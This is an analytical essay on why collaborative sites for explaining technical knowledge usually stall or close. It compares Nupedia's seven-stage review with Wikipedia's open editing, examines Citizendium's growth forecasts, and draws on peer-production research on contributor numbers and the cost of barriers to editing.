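# Why collaborative platforms for explaining technical knowledge usually fail

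## What these platforms are and how often they fail

An explanation platform is a website where several people write mainly to help readers understand a technical subject, though they may also record facts or argue with each other. Volunteers, academics and small companies have built such sites since the 1990s, covering general knowledge, mathematics, machine learning and, more recently, AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). Wikipedia is the famous success among shared reference and explanation sites more broadly. Most of the others have closed or stalled. A stalled site is still online but gains few new pages, revisions or contributors.

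Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can illustrate how an explanation platform differs from a reference work, a discussion forum and a textbook. A reference work states the rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), defines the symbols, and adds some history for readers who came to look something up. On a discussion forum, somebody asks why a positive medical test can still leave illness unlikely, a few people answer that person, and a month later somebody else asks again. A textbook author puts the rule after a chapter on conditional probability and sets exercises, and every reader gets the same order until the next edition.

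Contributors to an explanation platform start from what readers find difficult. To explain what a positive medical test means, one contributor might describe 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a disease. The test detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or about 8 percent. Another contributor might write a second page for readers who think in odds. The odds of having the disease start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 9, because an ill person is nine times as likely as a healthy one to test positive. This gives odds of 1 to 11, which is the same answer. Both pages would link to a page on conditional probability as a prerequisite. When readers reported getting stuck on a page, someone would rewrite it.

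The boundaries are loose in practice. Wikipedia's editors set out to write an encyclopedia, but people also read it for explanations. Its record belongs in the comparison because its editors faced the same problems of recruiting writers, checking their work and keeping pages current.

Many of these sites are wikis, websites whose readers can edit the pages. Ward Cunningham wrote the first wiki software in 1995, and nobody then saw it as a tool for writing encyclopedias. According to *But it wouldn’t be an encyclopedia; it would be a wiki* (2017), a history of the early software, pages on the first wikis often read like a stream of consciousness, and Cunningham advised Wikipedia's founders that a wiki and a general encyclopedia had contradictory goals. The early Wikipedians kept modifying the software as they wrote.

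Wikipedia is also the standard example of peer production, in which many mostly unpaid contributors make a shared work and choose their own tasks. That freedom attracts people, but *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (Champion and Hill, 2025) points out that contributors often choose tasks regardless of what readers need, so popular pages can be relatively poor. The paper found that more experienced contributors to English Wikipedia tend to work on the neglected pages, but a new site has no experienced contributors yet. The problem is probably worse for explanations than for facts, because one missing prerequisite page, which nobody is obliged to write, can make several others hard to understand.

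### Research debt

Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) makes the best-known argument for putting effort into explanation. The essay appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah helped found. Research debt is the effort newcomers must make because nobody explained a field's ideas well. The name comes from "technical debt", the later work that programmers create for themselves when they write software quickly.

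Olah and Carter support the idea with simple arithmetic. Suppose N researchers all want to understand one another. Each spends a hours writing up their own ideas and b hours working through each colleague's, or about a + bN hours in total. More careful writing raises a and lowers b. As a made-up example, in a field of 100 people, 10 hours of writing and 5 hours of reading per colleague come to 510 hours each. If everybody wrote for 40 hours and this cut the reading to 2 hours per colleague, the total would fall to 240. Olah and Carter argue that when b stays high, people protect themselves by specializing, and the field fragments.

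The same arithmetic may explain why the debt persists. If only one researcher goes from 10 hours of writing to 40, that researcher loses 30 hours, while the other 99 people save a total of 297 hours of reading. Olah and Carter think this kind of reason matters more than any wish to make one's work look difficult. In their experience, good researchers do not find it worthwhile to divert energy from new results, and those who would like to specialize in explaining have no career path and get little recognition for explaining as research.

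Their remedy is distillation, which means rewriting existing research so that it is easier to understand, without adding new results. (LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, has a *distillation and pedagogy* page that defines the term more loosely, to include any complex subject.) Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often needs new notation or a different way of dividing up the idea, and that finding one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that less skilled non-experts cannot do the work, and that one person writing a textbook cannot do enough of it. This supports having many experts write together, but it also limits the possible contributors to people who have other work to do. The essay is based on Olah and Carter's experience and has no data on how many researchers would distill if somebody supported them.

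### Ten projects and three tests

The main projects differ most in who could write and who had to approve the writing. The output counts below are rough, and the items counted range from short dictionary entries to interactive articles that took months to produce.

| Project | Years | Who could write | Who approved pages | Rough output | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nupedia | 2000–2003 | Volunteers, preferably experts | Expert reviewers, before publication | About two dozen articles | Closed |
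| Wikipedia | 2001– | Almost anyone | Nobody in advance; other editors correct afterwards | Millions of articles | Active |
| PlanetMath | 2001– | Registered members | Each entry's owner | Thousands of entries | Stalled |
| Stacks Project | 2005– | Anyone may send text or corrections | A maintainer | One text of several thousand pages | Active |
| Scholarpedia | 2006– | Chosen experts | Reviewers, then the article's curator (the named expert responsible for it) | Over a thousand articles | Stalled |
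| Citizendium | 2007– | People registered under real names | Expert editors, for approved versions | Thousands of drafts, few approved | Stalled |
| nLab | 2008– | Anyone | Nobody in advance | Over ten thousand pages | Active |
| Tricki | 2009– | Registered users | Nobody in advance | Hundreds of articles | Stalled |
| Distill | 2016–2021 | Researchers, by submission | Editors and reviewers | Dozens of articles | No longer publishing; archive online |
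| Arbital | 2015–2017 | Registered users | No expert review before publication | Hundreds of pages | Closed; pages moved to LessWrong |

Whether a given row counts as a failure depends on the test, and three are useful. A platform passes the writers test if people other than the founders wrote a substantial share of the material. It passes the readers test if it has finished pages that people read. It passes the upkeep test if, five years after launch, somebody is still correcting the pages and maintaining the software. Five years is arbitrary, but by then a founder's first enthusiasm and first grant have usually run out, and contributor numbers on large wikis tend to peak within a few years.

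A project can pass one of these and fail another. Nupedia had writers because it recruited outside experts, but *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports that it produced no more than two dozen articles in total. Distill did well with readers and then stopped. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* page lists five papers for that year, and the index ends in 2021.

Some statistical evidence from a different kind of site suggests that a community can attract more writers while attracting fewer readers. *How Founder Motivations, Goals, and Actions Influence Early Trajectories of Online Communities* (Kairam and Foote, 2024) surveyed 951 people who had just started a community on Reddit, a large discussion site, and followed the communities for 28 days. Founders who ranked a measure of quality first, such as good information or lively interaction, drew 59 percent fewer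 visitors but 75 percent more contributors than founders who ranked size first. Four weeks of data from a discussion site is weak evidence about an encyclopedia, but it is a reason not to use traffic to judge whether a site has a working community of writers.

### How often volunteer projects fail

People usually quote the failure rate from *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production*, Benjamin Mako Hill's 2013 doctoral thesis at MIT. Hill writes that the vast majority of attempts at peer production never attract even a second contributor, and that Wikipedia and Linux are exceptions.

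The closest data for wikis are slightly more encouraging. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, collected the full edit histories of 76,473 wikis on Wikia (now Fandom), a company that lets anyone start a public wiki for free. In April 2010 the median wiki had 6 contributors, 217 pages and 225 edits. The typical wiki therefore attracted more than one contributor, but little collaboration. The medians for pages and edits are nearly equal, which suggests that people rarely improved a page after it was created. Shaw and Hill call most of these wikis "small and uncollaborative". To find groups large enough to study, they kept only the top 1 percent, where the smallest wiki had 69 contributing accounts.

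Little had changed eight years later. In *A Wikia census*, Jimenez-Diaz, Serrano and Arroyo (2018) counted 338,949 wikis on the same service. Half had at most 5 registered users and 9 articles, 90 percent had at most 16 users, and 1 percent had more than 210. The researchers also checked a few of the wikis less than a year old by hand, and found that many were empty, with a single user who seemed to be practising.

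Hill's sentence fits software better. Krishnamurthy's *Cave or Community?* examined 100 mature open-source programs on the hosting site SourceForge. These were the successful projects, yet the most common number of developers was one and the median was four. *Macro Studies of FOSS Ecology*, which covers 200,000 SourceForge projects between 2005 and 2009, also reports that a high number had a single developer. Healy and Schussman's *The Ecology of Open-Source Software Development* found strong collaboration in only a tiny number of projects. These findings suggest that a new volunteer project should expect a handful of contributors at best, and little work on one another's material.

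It is less clear that all these small projects failed. The Community Data Science Collective's *Why do people start new online communities and projects?* summarizes a survey of several hundred Wikia founders, in which 46 percent had planned their wiki for only a few hours or minutes and few hoped for anything large. A fan who wanted a tidy list of episodes and made one did not fail. But nearly half of the founders put high-quality information first among their goals, and those founders were less likely to plan on recruiting contributors. This is more worrying for explanation platforms, since somebody who starts a site because the existing explanations are bad is likely to be this kind of founder.

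The evidence does not show that explanation platforms fail more often than other volunteer projects. All ten projects in the table found writers beyond their founders, which puts them well above the ordinary wiki. Three of the ten are active in 2026, which is no worse than the survival rate of wikis on Wikia. Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues found that few Wikia wikis had lasted more than ten years, and compared their ages to those of a population with a high death rate and short life expectancy.

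This comparison makes the explanation platforms look better than they should, though, because their founders planned for months or years and often had money, reputations and expert friends, and a hobby wiki has none of these. One would expect a much better survival rate with such advantages, although it is uncertain how much a founder matters. Foote and Contractor (2018), in *The Behavior and Network Position of Peer Production Founders*, tried to predict the growth of new Wikia wikis from the earlier activity and connections of 470 founders and found only weak, noisy relationships. That result covers only a minority of the wikis, because nearly 90 percent had founders who were new to the site.

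An ordinary wiki fails because too few people contribute. The platforms in the table attracted contributors, but most could not get enough finished pages from them or could not keep the work going. Alexei Andreev, who led the building of Arbital, concluded that collaborative explanation is "just not a thing that can easily work". He may be right that it is unusually hard, since a contributor can add a fact to a page without reading the rest of it but has to follow a chain of reasoning to add to it. But nLab and the Stacks Project have kept going for well over a decade on some of the most difficult material in mathematics, so the difficulty of the subject cannot be the whole explanation.

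### Limits of the evidence

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and they differ in subject, decade, funding, software and rules. The difference in decade alone could make comparisons misleading. Hill and Shaw observe that nearly all the emblematic peer production communities date from before 2010, and they suspect, on evidence they call sketchy, that companies have since taken over areas such communities once held. Distill and Arbital, the only projects in the table that started after 2010, both ended, and either their design or their late start may have been the reason. Luck may also have affected which projects succeeded. In *Wikipedia's heritage*, Reagle cites happenstance, along with vision and practicality, to explain why a global online encyclopedia finally appeared when it did.

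Much of the detail about individual projects comes from the people who ran them. Andreev warns at the start of the *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that the dates are fuzzy and some events may be out of order, though three colleagues had reviewed the text. Founders writing at the time had an interest in promoting their projects. The *selected project writings* of Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and then started Citizendium, include a March 2007 essay on why Citizendium would probably succeed. Even the most careful comparison, Hill's *Almost Wikipedia* (2013), relies on archives and 11 interviews, chiefly with project initiators. The record includes almost nothing from people who tried a site once and left. Later accounts also contain errors. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) dates Distill's launch to 2018, a year after Olah and Carter's essay appeared there.

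The most serious gap is the projects that nobody remembers. When Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues began their census, Wikia's index listed 406,096 wikis. About one in six of the entries (65,683) led to dead sites, but the index still recorded their names. Interpedia, a collaborative encyclopedia that Nieman Lab dates from late 1993 to mid-1994, is known today largely because researchers went looking for Wikipedia's forerunners. If two graduate students had started a site to explain their subject in 2008 and let the domain lapse in 2009, they would have left nothing to find. The true share of failures is therefore almost certainly higher than the seven in ten in the table.

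## Checking before or after publication: Nupedia and Wikipedia

Nupedia and Wikipedia come close to an experiment on when to check volunteers' work. Jimmy Wales paid for both through Bomis, a small web company he partly owned, and employed Larry Sanger to organize both. Many of the same volunteers worked on the two sites. The main difference was that Nupedia had pre-publication review, which meant somebody had to approve a page before readers could see it. On Wikipedia a page appeared as soon as somebody saved it, and other people corrected it later. By January 2002 Nupedia had about 25 articles after nearly two years, and Wikipedia had about 20,000 after one.

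### Nupedia's seven stages

Nupedia opened in March 2000. Sanger negotiated its seven-stage procedure with an Advisory Board of editors and reviewers, most of whom had doctorates. An editor first assigned the topic to a writer, then looked for a lead reviewer who was an expert in the subject. The lead reviewer went through the draft, and then other members could comment on it in an open review. Lead copyeditors then corrected the language, after which other members could do the same. In the last stage, the article received final approval and was formatted for the web.

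Nupedia's writers did not need a degree. The editors wanted an expert if one would write a much better article on the topic, but otherwise any good writer could take it. The policy required editors to be "true experts" and, with few exceptions, to hold doctorates. In his 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, Sanger denies the story that people had to fax in their degrees. He usually matched a person's name and email address to a web page, and remembers asking for a fax once.

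Sanger gives no times for the separate stages. The first article to pass all seven, Christoph Hust's on atonality, came out in June or July 2000. If Hust started on the day the site opened, each stage took at most three weeks on average. Academics put up with longer waits at journals, but publishing in a journal helps their careers in a way that writing for Nupedia probably did not.

The volunteers ran this process by email and mailing list until about December 2000, when a programmer hired by Bomis finished a web version. By then Wales and Sanger had concluded that seven stages would be too slow even on the web.

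### What got through

| Date | Nupedia: approved articles | Wikipedia: articles |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | 1 | Not yet started |
| November 2000 | 2 long, at least 4 brief | Not yet started |
| End of January 2001 | Fewer than 24 | About 600 |
| March 2001 | 21 | 1,300 |
| May 2001 | Just over 20 | 3,900 |
| July 2001 | Just over 20 | 6,000 |
| October 2001 | About 25 | 13,000 |
| January 2002 | About 25 | About 20,000 |

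These counts are approximate. Wales told *Wired* that Nupedia had 12 articles after 18 months and more than $250,000, while Sanger says it had just over 20. Most later writers give 24, but Reagle notes in *How many articles did Nupedia have?!?* that people rarely give a source for that number. The counts differ partly because a few subjects had both a short and a long version. The final list has 27 entries on 24 subjects, and 23 of those entries are short versions, so Nupedia produced even less than the usual figure suggests.

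Wikipedia's article count also makes it look better than it was. Sanger describes many of the original drafts, including some of his own, as "basically garbage". But even if only one in a hundred of the 20,000 articles had been as good as Nupedia's, Wikipedia would have had 200 good articles, eight times Nupedia's total.

A review process with many stages can lose most of its drafts even if each stage passes most of the drafts it receives. A draft may stop because a reviewer rejects it or never replies, or because the writer gives up. If 70 percent of drafts survive each of seven stages, about 8 percent (0.7^7) survive them all. To publish half of its drafts, a seven-stage site would need about 91 percent to survive each stage.

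Nupedia's real figures are similar. Late in 2001 it had about 25 approved articles and, as Sanger vaguely recalls, more than 150 drafts in progress. Only two more articles were approved after that year, so nearly all of those drafts failed. If 25 out of 175 drafts got through, the average survival rate per stage was about 76 percent. This is a crude estimate, since the stages were not independent (a determined writer would probably get through all of them) and many of the drafts may have been stuck near the beginning. It also leaves out delay, which probably caused more drafts to be lost at each stage, because volunteers who wait months for a reader can lose interest.

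### Why Nupedia was slow

Sanger thinks press accounts from 2004 and 2005 were not quite right to say that Nupedia failed because experts had set the standard too high. In 2000 he had believed that a credible encyclopedia needed both experts in charge and an unusually rigorous process. By 2005 he still believed it needed experts in charge, but thought the rigorous process had been redundant. He writes that he was wrong to assume that many volunteers would patiently find their way through such a complicated system.

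Sanger also blames neglect for Nupedia's failure. During 2001 Wales asked him to spend more and more time on Wikipedia. The Advisory Board was strongly committed to rigor and took until the winter to accept a simpler review system. An editor would look at each submission and pass it to one reviewer, who would accept or reject it. Sanger never found time to set this up. Bomis was losing money after the dot-com crash and laid him off in February 2002. He later offered to find Nupedia a new owner, and then to buy it himself, but Wales took up neither offer. The site went offline in 2003 after server trouble.

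The dates suggest that Nupedia failed mainly because of its process. In 2000, before Wikipedia existed, Nupedia had a full-time editor-in-chief, a hired programmer and, for part of the year, an assistant whose only job was recruiting, yet it published only a handful of articles. Neglect cannot explain that low output, though it does explain why nobody repaired the process once its faults were obvious.

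Sanger believes the two-step system would have produced thousands of articles very quickly, which seems optimistic. If 70 percent of drafts had survived each step, 49 percent would have got through instead of 8 percent, but Nupedia's 175 drafts would still have yielded only about 86 articles. Thousands of articles would have required thousands of new drafts. The complicated system may also have discouraged people from starting articles, and Sanger says the board was coming round to this view. Nobody tried the simpler system, so we can't know how many more people would have written.

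### How Wikipedia checked its pages

Wikipedia began as another attempt to speed up Nupedia. In late 2000 Sanger wrote two or three proposals for a simpler editing system, but Wales rejected them because they needed too much expensive programming. On 2 January 2001 a friend, Ben Kovitz, explained Ward Cunningham's wiki software to Sanger over dinner, and it avoided that problem. Eight days later Nupedia had a wiki where the public was to draft articles for the seven-stage process. Most of the Advisory Board wanted nothing to do with it, so Sanger and Wales gave it a separate name and address, and Wikipedia opened on 15 January.

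Anyone could now change a page, and the software logged the changes so that others could see and undo them. Wikipedia's own page about Nupedia is an example, with early versions preserved in *NuPedia*, part of the Wikipedia 10K Redux reconstruction of early Wikipedia pages. On 17 January the page was a single sentence boasting that Nupedia would soon be the greatest encyclopedia in history. By 21 January a visitor had asked underneath what would stop somebody from putting rubbish in it and how anyone would get a good expert for nothing. Those questions were gone by 3 March. On 7 March the page opened with a plain definition of Nupedia, and somebody had added "we hope" to the boast.

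Nobody had to approve any of these changes, and the page improved. But readers may have seen the heckle for up to six weeks, and the boast about the greatest encyclopedia in history remained through all the revisions. With checking after publication, the quality of a page on any given day depends on who happened to visit it before.

This system also made heavy demands on experts. Sanger remembers two historians with doctorates, J. Hoffman Kemp and Michael Tinkler, who wrote about their own fields under their real names and got drawn into silly disputes with difficult contributors. He thinks many others came and left quietly for the same reason. A Nupedia reviewer could approve an article and move on, but an expert on Wikipedia might have to defend the same paragraph repeatedly. In late 2002 Sanger proposed leaving Wikipedia as it was and having experts approve particular versions of its articles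 on a separate site. Wikipedia's contributors showed little interest, and Sanger gave up the plan, partly because he did not want to ask busy academics to deal with them. His next encyclopedia, Citizendium, gave experts formal authority.

### Eight encyclopedias compared

In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Sanger gives nine reasons why Wikipedia worked. Four are about how easy it was to take part: anyone could contribute, editing took little learning, nobody signed the articles, and unfinished drafts were welcome. He also credits the free licence, the insistence on building an encyclopedia rather than a debate forum or a dictionary, a neutrality rule, a core of good writers from Nupedia, and visitors from Google.

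A participant's list of nine reasons is hard to test against a single success. Hill tried to narrow down the reasons by comparing Wikipedia with seven other English-language encyclopedia projects. These were Interpedia (1993–1994), The Distributed Encyclopedia (1997–1998), Everything2 (from 1998), h2g2 (from 1999), The Info Network (2000–2003), Nupedia, and GNUpedia, which started in 2001 and soon merged with Nupedia. Hill drew on 11 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and 3 hours, and about 3,000 pages of archived text. Several of the seven projects built lasting volunteer communities, but none came near Wikipedia's size.

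Hill first proposes that Wikipedia attracted contributors because they were already familiar with encyclopedias. Anyone who has used one knows roughly what belongs in an article and what tone to write it in. Some founders of other projects had wanted to invent something new. According to Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), one told Hill that the project would explore what an online reference work could be. A goal that open leaves a volunteer unsure what to write.

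The second proposition is that contributing to Wikipedia took very little effort. A visitor could fix one sentence and never come back. Hill argues that many contributions of this size added up to articles. On Nupedia, a person with ten minutes to spare could only comment on somebody else's draft.

Hill's third proposition is that Wikipedia benefited from making it hard to tell who had written an article, even though this meant contributors got no credit. Hill argues that people are more willing to change a text that doesn't belong to anybody, and that they feel less pressure to write something brilliant when their name is not at the top. At Nupedia an editor assigned each article to a writer, so a stranger who wanted to improve it was interfering with that writer's work.

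Nupedia was as much an encyclopedia as Wikipedia, so the familiarity of the format cannot explain why Wikipedia did so much better, although it may explain Wikipedia's lead over Everything2 or h2g2. The comparison with Nupedia suggests that easier contribution and weaker ownership of articles helped Wikipedia, but it cannot show which mattered more, because Wikipedia changed both at once.

The whole study has a similar weakness, because it compares eight projects of which only one was a great success. Any feature unique to Wikipedia will therefore look like a cause of that success. Hill presented the results as propositions and planned to test them later on a larger dataset.

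When Hill spoke about this work at Harvard in October 2011, he also proposed a fourth explanation, that Wikipedia's founders had concentrated on content instead of technology. Nieman Lab reports that Wikipedia was the only one of the eight that did not build its own software, though its contributors later modified the wiki program. GNUpedia had several people working on infrastructure and nobody working on articles. One founder had expected a community to write the content, but found that none existed.

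The abstract of the 2013 paper lists only three propositions, and Hill has given no public reason for the change. When the 2011 talk was announced, Hill called the findings preliminary and was still doing interviews, which may help explain it. Hill kept the idea at least until the following summer. *Wikimania 2012* (2018), a listener's notes on a later talk by Hill, mentions a project with 200 people, three competing versions of the software and only test content. Hill may have decided that the evidence was too weak, or that simple existing software was just one way of making it easy to contribute.

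Nupedia's history fits the fourth proposition. Sanger spent much of the autumn of 2000 helping to move Nupedia's process from email to the web, although the process itself did not work. Fifteen years later, Arbital's founders also put software first.

### Other explanations

The free licence cannot explain the gap between Nupedia and Wikipedia, because both had one. Anybody could copy and reuse Nupedia's articles from the start, and in January 2001 it adopted the GNU Free Documentation License, which Wikipedia also used. Licensing may have mattered more for other projects. Mike Linksvayer, who wrote *Almost Wikipedias and innovation in free collaboration projects* (2011) after watching a recording of Hill's talk, looked up the licence terms of several older ones. The Distributed Encyclopedia had an impractical licence, and Everything2 did not require a free one, so most of its entries had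 a single author. A licence that lets people rewrite each other's text seems to be necessary for a site like Wikipedia, but it is not sufficient.

Search traffic is a more plausible explanation. Sanger saw in the server logs that each time Google indexed Wikipedia, more people arrived, and some of them wrote new pages for Google to index. This loop could have turned a small early lead into a huge one, but it could not have created the lead, because Google needs pages to index. Wikipedia had about 600 articles after two weeks, and most of its writers by then had probably come through Nupedia or heard Sanger promote it.

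The article counts for later in 2001 do not show compounding growth from search traffic either. Wikipedians added about 67 articles a day between 8 July and 7 August, 97 a day in the following month, 72 a day until 4 October, and about 65 a day from then until January. The busiest period came just after Slashdot, a popular technology site, linked to one of Sanger's articles. New articles are an incomplete measure, because people were also improving old ones, but the steady additions look more consistent with a regular supply of newcomers than with explosive growth.

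Timing probably explains why Interpedia failed, since few people had web access in 1993, but it does not explain the failure of Nupedia, which was running in the same months as Wikipedia. Luck is much harder to rule out, because January 2001 was full of the happenstance that Reagle cites. If Kovitz had moved to San Diego a year later, or if the Advisory Board had liked the wiki and kept it as a drafting area for the seven stages, Wikipedia might not exist. Such accidents explain how Wikipedia came to have an open editing system, but they are a weaker explanation of why thousands of people used it.

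### What a small barrier costs

Better evidence on the effort of contributing comes from wikis that changed one rule. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis on Wikia that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required an account, which takes a minute or two to create. For each wiki, they estimated the trend over the eight weeks before and after the change, and measured the jump when the rule came in. They counted an edit as bad if somebody later undid it completely.

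| Per week, in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words (each word counted once for every later revision it survives, up to seven) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The rule worked very well against vandalism. It also prevented 208 good edits a week while stopping 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. The number of new contributors with accounts rose from 6.6 to 8.1 a week, but this increase is not statistically significant when the largest wikis are excluded.

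The rule required nothing new of people who already had accounts, yet the number of their edits that others kept fell by about 37 percent. Hill and Shaw think that edits by strangers, even poor ones, give regular members something to respond to. If this is right, requiring accounts also reduces the work done by people who already have them.

These wikis may have differed from others because their administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, and Hill and Shaw do not claim that their results extend to wikis that never required accounts. The effects also varied a lot, with kept edits falling in 86 of the wikis and rising in 50. But an unpublished study by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found a similar loss of 25 to 30 percent when it asked people to register. Sanger guessed in 2005 that making people sign in would not have mattered very much to Wikipedia, apart from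 slowing its early growth somewhat. He was probably too optimistic, and a seven-stage review is a far higher barrier than an account.

In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), Tran, Champion and colleagues found little evidence that checking edits before publication is a mistake, although they had expected to. They studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had installed FlaggedRevs, a program that holds back edits by newcomers and people without accounts. Readers see the last approved version of a page until a trusted contributor has looked at the new one. Newcomers with accounts become trusted automatically once they meet the thresholds their edition sets.

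The system was very effective at hiding bad edits from readers. Some evidence suggested that it discouraged people without accounts from editing, but it had at most a moderate effect on the total number of edits. People did not write better edits because they knew somebody would check them, although this had been one of the arguments for the system.

FlaggedRevs and Nupedia both required a check before publication, but Nupedia's took much more work. The Wikipedia editions using FlaggedRevs had one check, for vandalism and obvious mistakes, and established contributors skipped it. Each edition also had a large group of people who could do the checking. At Nupedia, every writer had to go through the whole process for every article, and much of it was about whether the article was good enough. Under FlaggedRevs, writers were finished once they saved the page, and only the public display had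 to wait. The comparison suggests that the amount of work a check requires from writers and reviewers matters more than whether it happens before or after publication.

### What a specialist explanation site can copy

The technical advantages are now the easiest to copy. Good wiki software and standard free licences cost nothing, and a founder can put both in place in an afternoon.

Familiarity is harder to achieve, because explanations have no single standard form. A page on Bayes' rule could be a proof, a worked medical example, a set of exercises or a dialogue, and a new contributor may not know which to write. Founders can reduce the problem by choosing a form that people in the field already write, such as lecture notes. A commenter on Linksvayer's post doubted that familiarity was the real cause. Encyclopedias may have kept their form because it is useful, and a less familiar form could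 then also attract writers if readers found it more useful. Hill's eight cases cannot show whether familiarity or usefulness was the cause.

A specialist site can make only some contributions easy. A visitor can fix a symbol, add an example or mark the sentence where they got lost, and the site should let them do it without an account if it can handle the spam. Reordering an argument will always take more effort. The six-to-one ratio on Wikia may also not apply to a specialist site. A wrong episode date on a fan wiki does little harm, whereas a wrong step in a derivation can make the rest of the page useless to a beginner, the reader least able to notice it. If one such error does more harm than six small improvements do good, requiring accounts is worth losing those improvements.

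Weak ownership conflicts with experts' desire for credit. Olah and Carter complained that researchers get little credit for explaining things, and unsigned pages would give them even less. Listing contributors at the foot of the page might satisfy some people without making others afraid to edit, but the more credit one person gets, the more the page looks like that person's property.

Of Wikipedia's advantages, the one a small site lacks most is a large number of readers. Suppose each qualified reader of a page has a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular error and fixing it. With 500 such readers a month, the chance that the error survives the month is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. With 20 readers a month, it is 0.99^20, or 82 percent, and the error still has a 9 percent chance of surviving a year. The 1 percent is invented, but any similar figure would give a large difference between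 the two pages. A site with few expert readers therefore needs somebody who has agreed to check new pages. Reading each page once, promptly, and keeping the draft visible and labelled as unchecked until then would avoid most of Nupedia's problems.

Wikipedia also started with people Nupedia had recruited. Sanger and a paid assistant had spent nearly a year sending emails, giving interviews and posting to mailing lists, and by January 2001 Nupedia's announcement list had about 2,000 people on it. Sanger thinks this is a large part of why Wikipedia got going so fast. The people on the list had signed up to write an encyclopedia, most had been unable to get anything published, and Wikipedia let them start the same day. In a research field with a few hundred active members, a founder could hardly assemble a list that long, and would need a much larger share of a shorter list to write.

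## Giving experts authority over pages: Citizendium and Scholarpedia

Nupedia published articles only after experts approved them, while Wikipedia gave experts no special authority. In 2006 two encyclopedias tried arrangements in between. Larry Sanger's Citizendium let the public write and publish, but experts settled disputes and approved finished versions. On Scholarpedia, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich founded, an expert wrote each article and controlled later changes to it. Citizendium had 113 approved articles after about three years. Scholarpedia reached about 1,800 articles and then almost stopped adding them.

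### Citizendium's rules

Sanger announced Citizendium in September 2006, ran a private pilot from October and opened the site to readers in March 2007. It ran on Wikipedia's software, and a new page appeared as soon as its author saved it, but the rules for contributors were much stricter.

Citizendium required contributors to use their real names and accept a social contract. Moderators called constables vetted each application and did not accept free email addresses, according to HaeB's *Lessons from Citizendium* (2009), a talk by a Wikipedia contributor at Wikimania, the annual Wikipedia conference. One constable had seen these requirements put off valuable contributors, but was still confident of getting an application for a cat approved.

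Citizendium called experts with authority "editors" and everyone else "authors". Sanger told Chillingworth for *Expert edition* (2006) that editors had to list their credentials on a user page and link to independent evidence of them. Editors could settle disputes about articles in their own field, and authors had to accept their decisions. Good work on the site did not make anyone an editor. In a comment under Rough Type's *What will kill Citizendium*, an author with a first-class degree but no publications complained that Sanger had ruled out promoting them, although they had twice won the Draft of the Week award.

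Editors could also approve an article. This took either one editor who had not worked on it or three editors who all agreed. Citizendium then locked the approved version, and authors kept editing a separate draft until editors approved a newer version. HaeB notes that the process included no systematic check of facts or spelling.

Sanger originally planned to copy all of Wikipedia and improve it. Rough Type's *Citizendium dumps Wikipedia* reports that he changed his mind because the early contributors had become "disheartened" at having to start by repairing mediocre articles. In January 2007 he deleted every copied article that nobody had changed, so Citizendium's contributors had to write most of the encyclopedia themselves.

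### The forecast of a million articles

At the end of October 2007, Citizendium had about 3,200 live articles, meaning those its own contributors were working on. More than 2,000 people had author accounts, and over 200 accounts made edits each month. In *The Citizendium one year on*, Sanger predicted at least 100,000 articles by 2011 and a million by 2015. Contributors were starting 7 articles a day in July and 14 a day by mid-October, and Sanger expected this rate to at least double every year.

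He also discussed what would happen if the total number of articles doubled every year, which is a different assumption. With t as the number of years after October 2007, and 14 articles a day taken as 5,110 a year, the possibilities are:

- total doubles every year: 3,200 × 2^t
- daily rate doubles every year: 3,200 + (5,110 / ln 2) × (2^t − 1)
- rate stays at 14 a day: 3,200 + 5,110 × t

| Date | Total doubles | Rate doubles | Steady 14 a day | Actual articles |
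|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| January 2009 | 7,500 | 13,100 | 9,500 | 9,119 |
| August 2009 | 11,400 | 22,000 | 12,500 | About 12,000 |

In August 2009 Citizendium had a little over half the articles that Sanger's forecast implied. The total was still slightly ahead of yearly doubling, so somebody looking only at the article count could have believed that growth was on course. The daily rate was the better warning because it was not rising. It averaged about 13 articles a day both up to January 2009 and from then until August. At a steady 14 a day, the total would grow by 160 percent in the first year, 61 percent in the second and 38 percent in the third. By October 2011 it would reach 23,600 articles, compared with 51,200 under yearly doubling and about 114,000 at Sanger's doubling rate.

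The articles were also getting shorter. The median length was 562 words in July 2007, according to Citizendium's statistics page. It had fallen to 476 when Sanger made his forecast, 339 by the time Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, published *Citizendium 2* (2008), and 151 by May 2010. The decline was partly deliberate, since Sanger had encouraged people in November 2007 to start articles of only a couple of sentences, hoping to increase activity. So although the number of new pages held steady, people were writing less.

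Sanger had admitted that Citizendium might "muddle on" at 14 articles a day for ever, but thought it unlikely. That rate would have produced about 94,000 articles by September 2025, when Citizendium had 16,440, along with 3,744 "lemma" pages that contain little more than a definition. It has gained less than one article a day on average since August 2009, and the total has fallen from 17,956 in July 2023. Sanger (2026), in *A few notes about Wikipedia's article "Citizendium"*, attributes the fall to cleaning up, and says that more than 15,000 decent articles, produced on almost no budget, are "nothing to sneeze at".

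His forecast had assumed a tipping point. Many people with accounts were waiting to see whether Citizendium would last, and he thought a burst of activity would convince them all at once. But people who are waiting for proof of success will also take a quiet site as proof of failure, and in March 2010 only 90 people made an edit.

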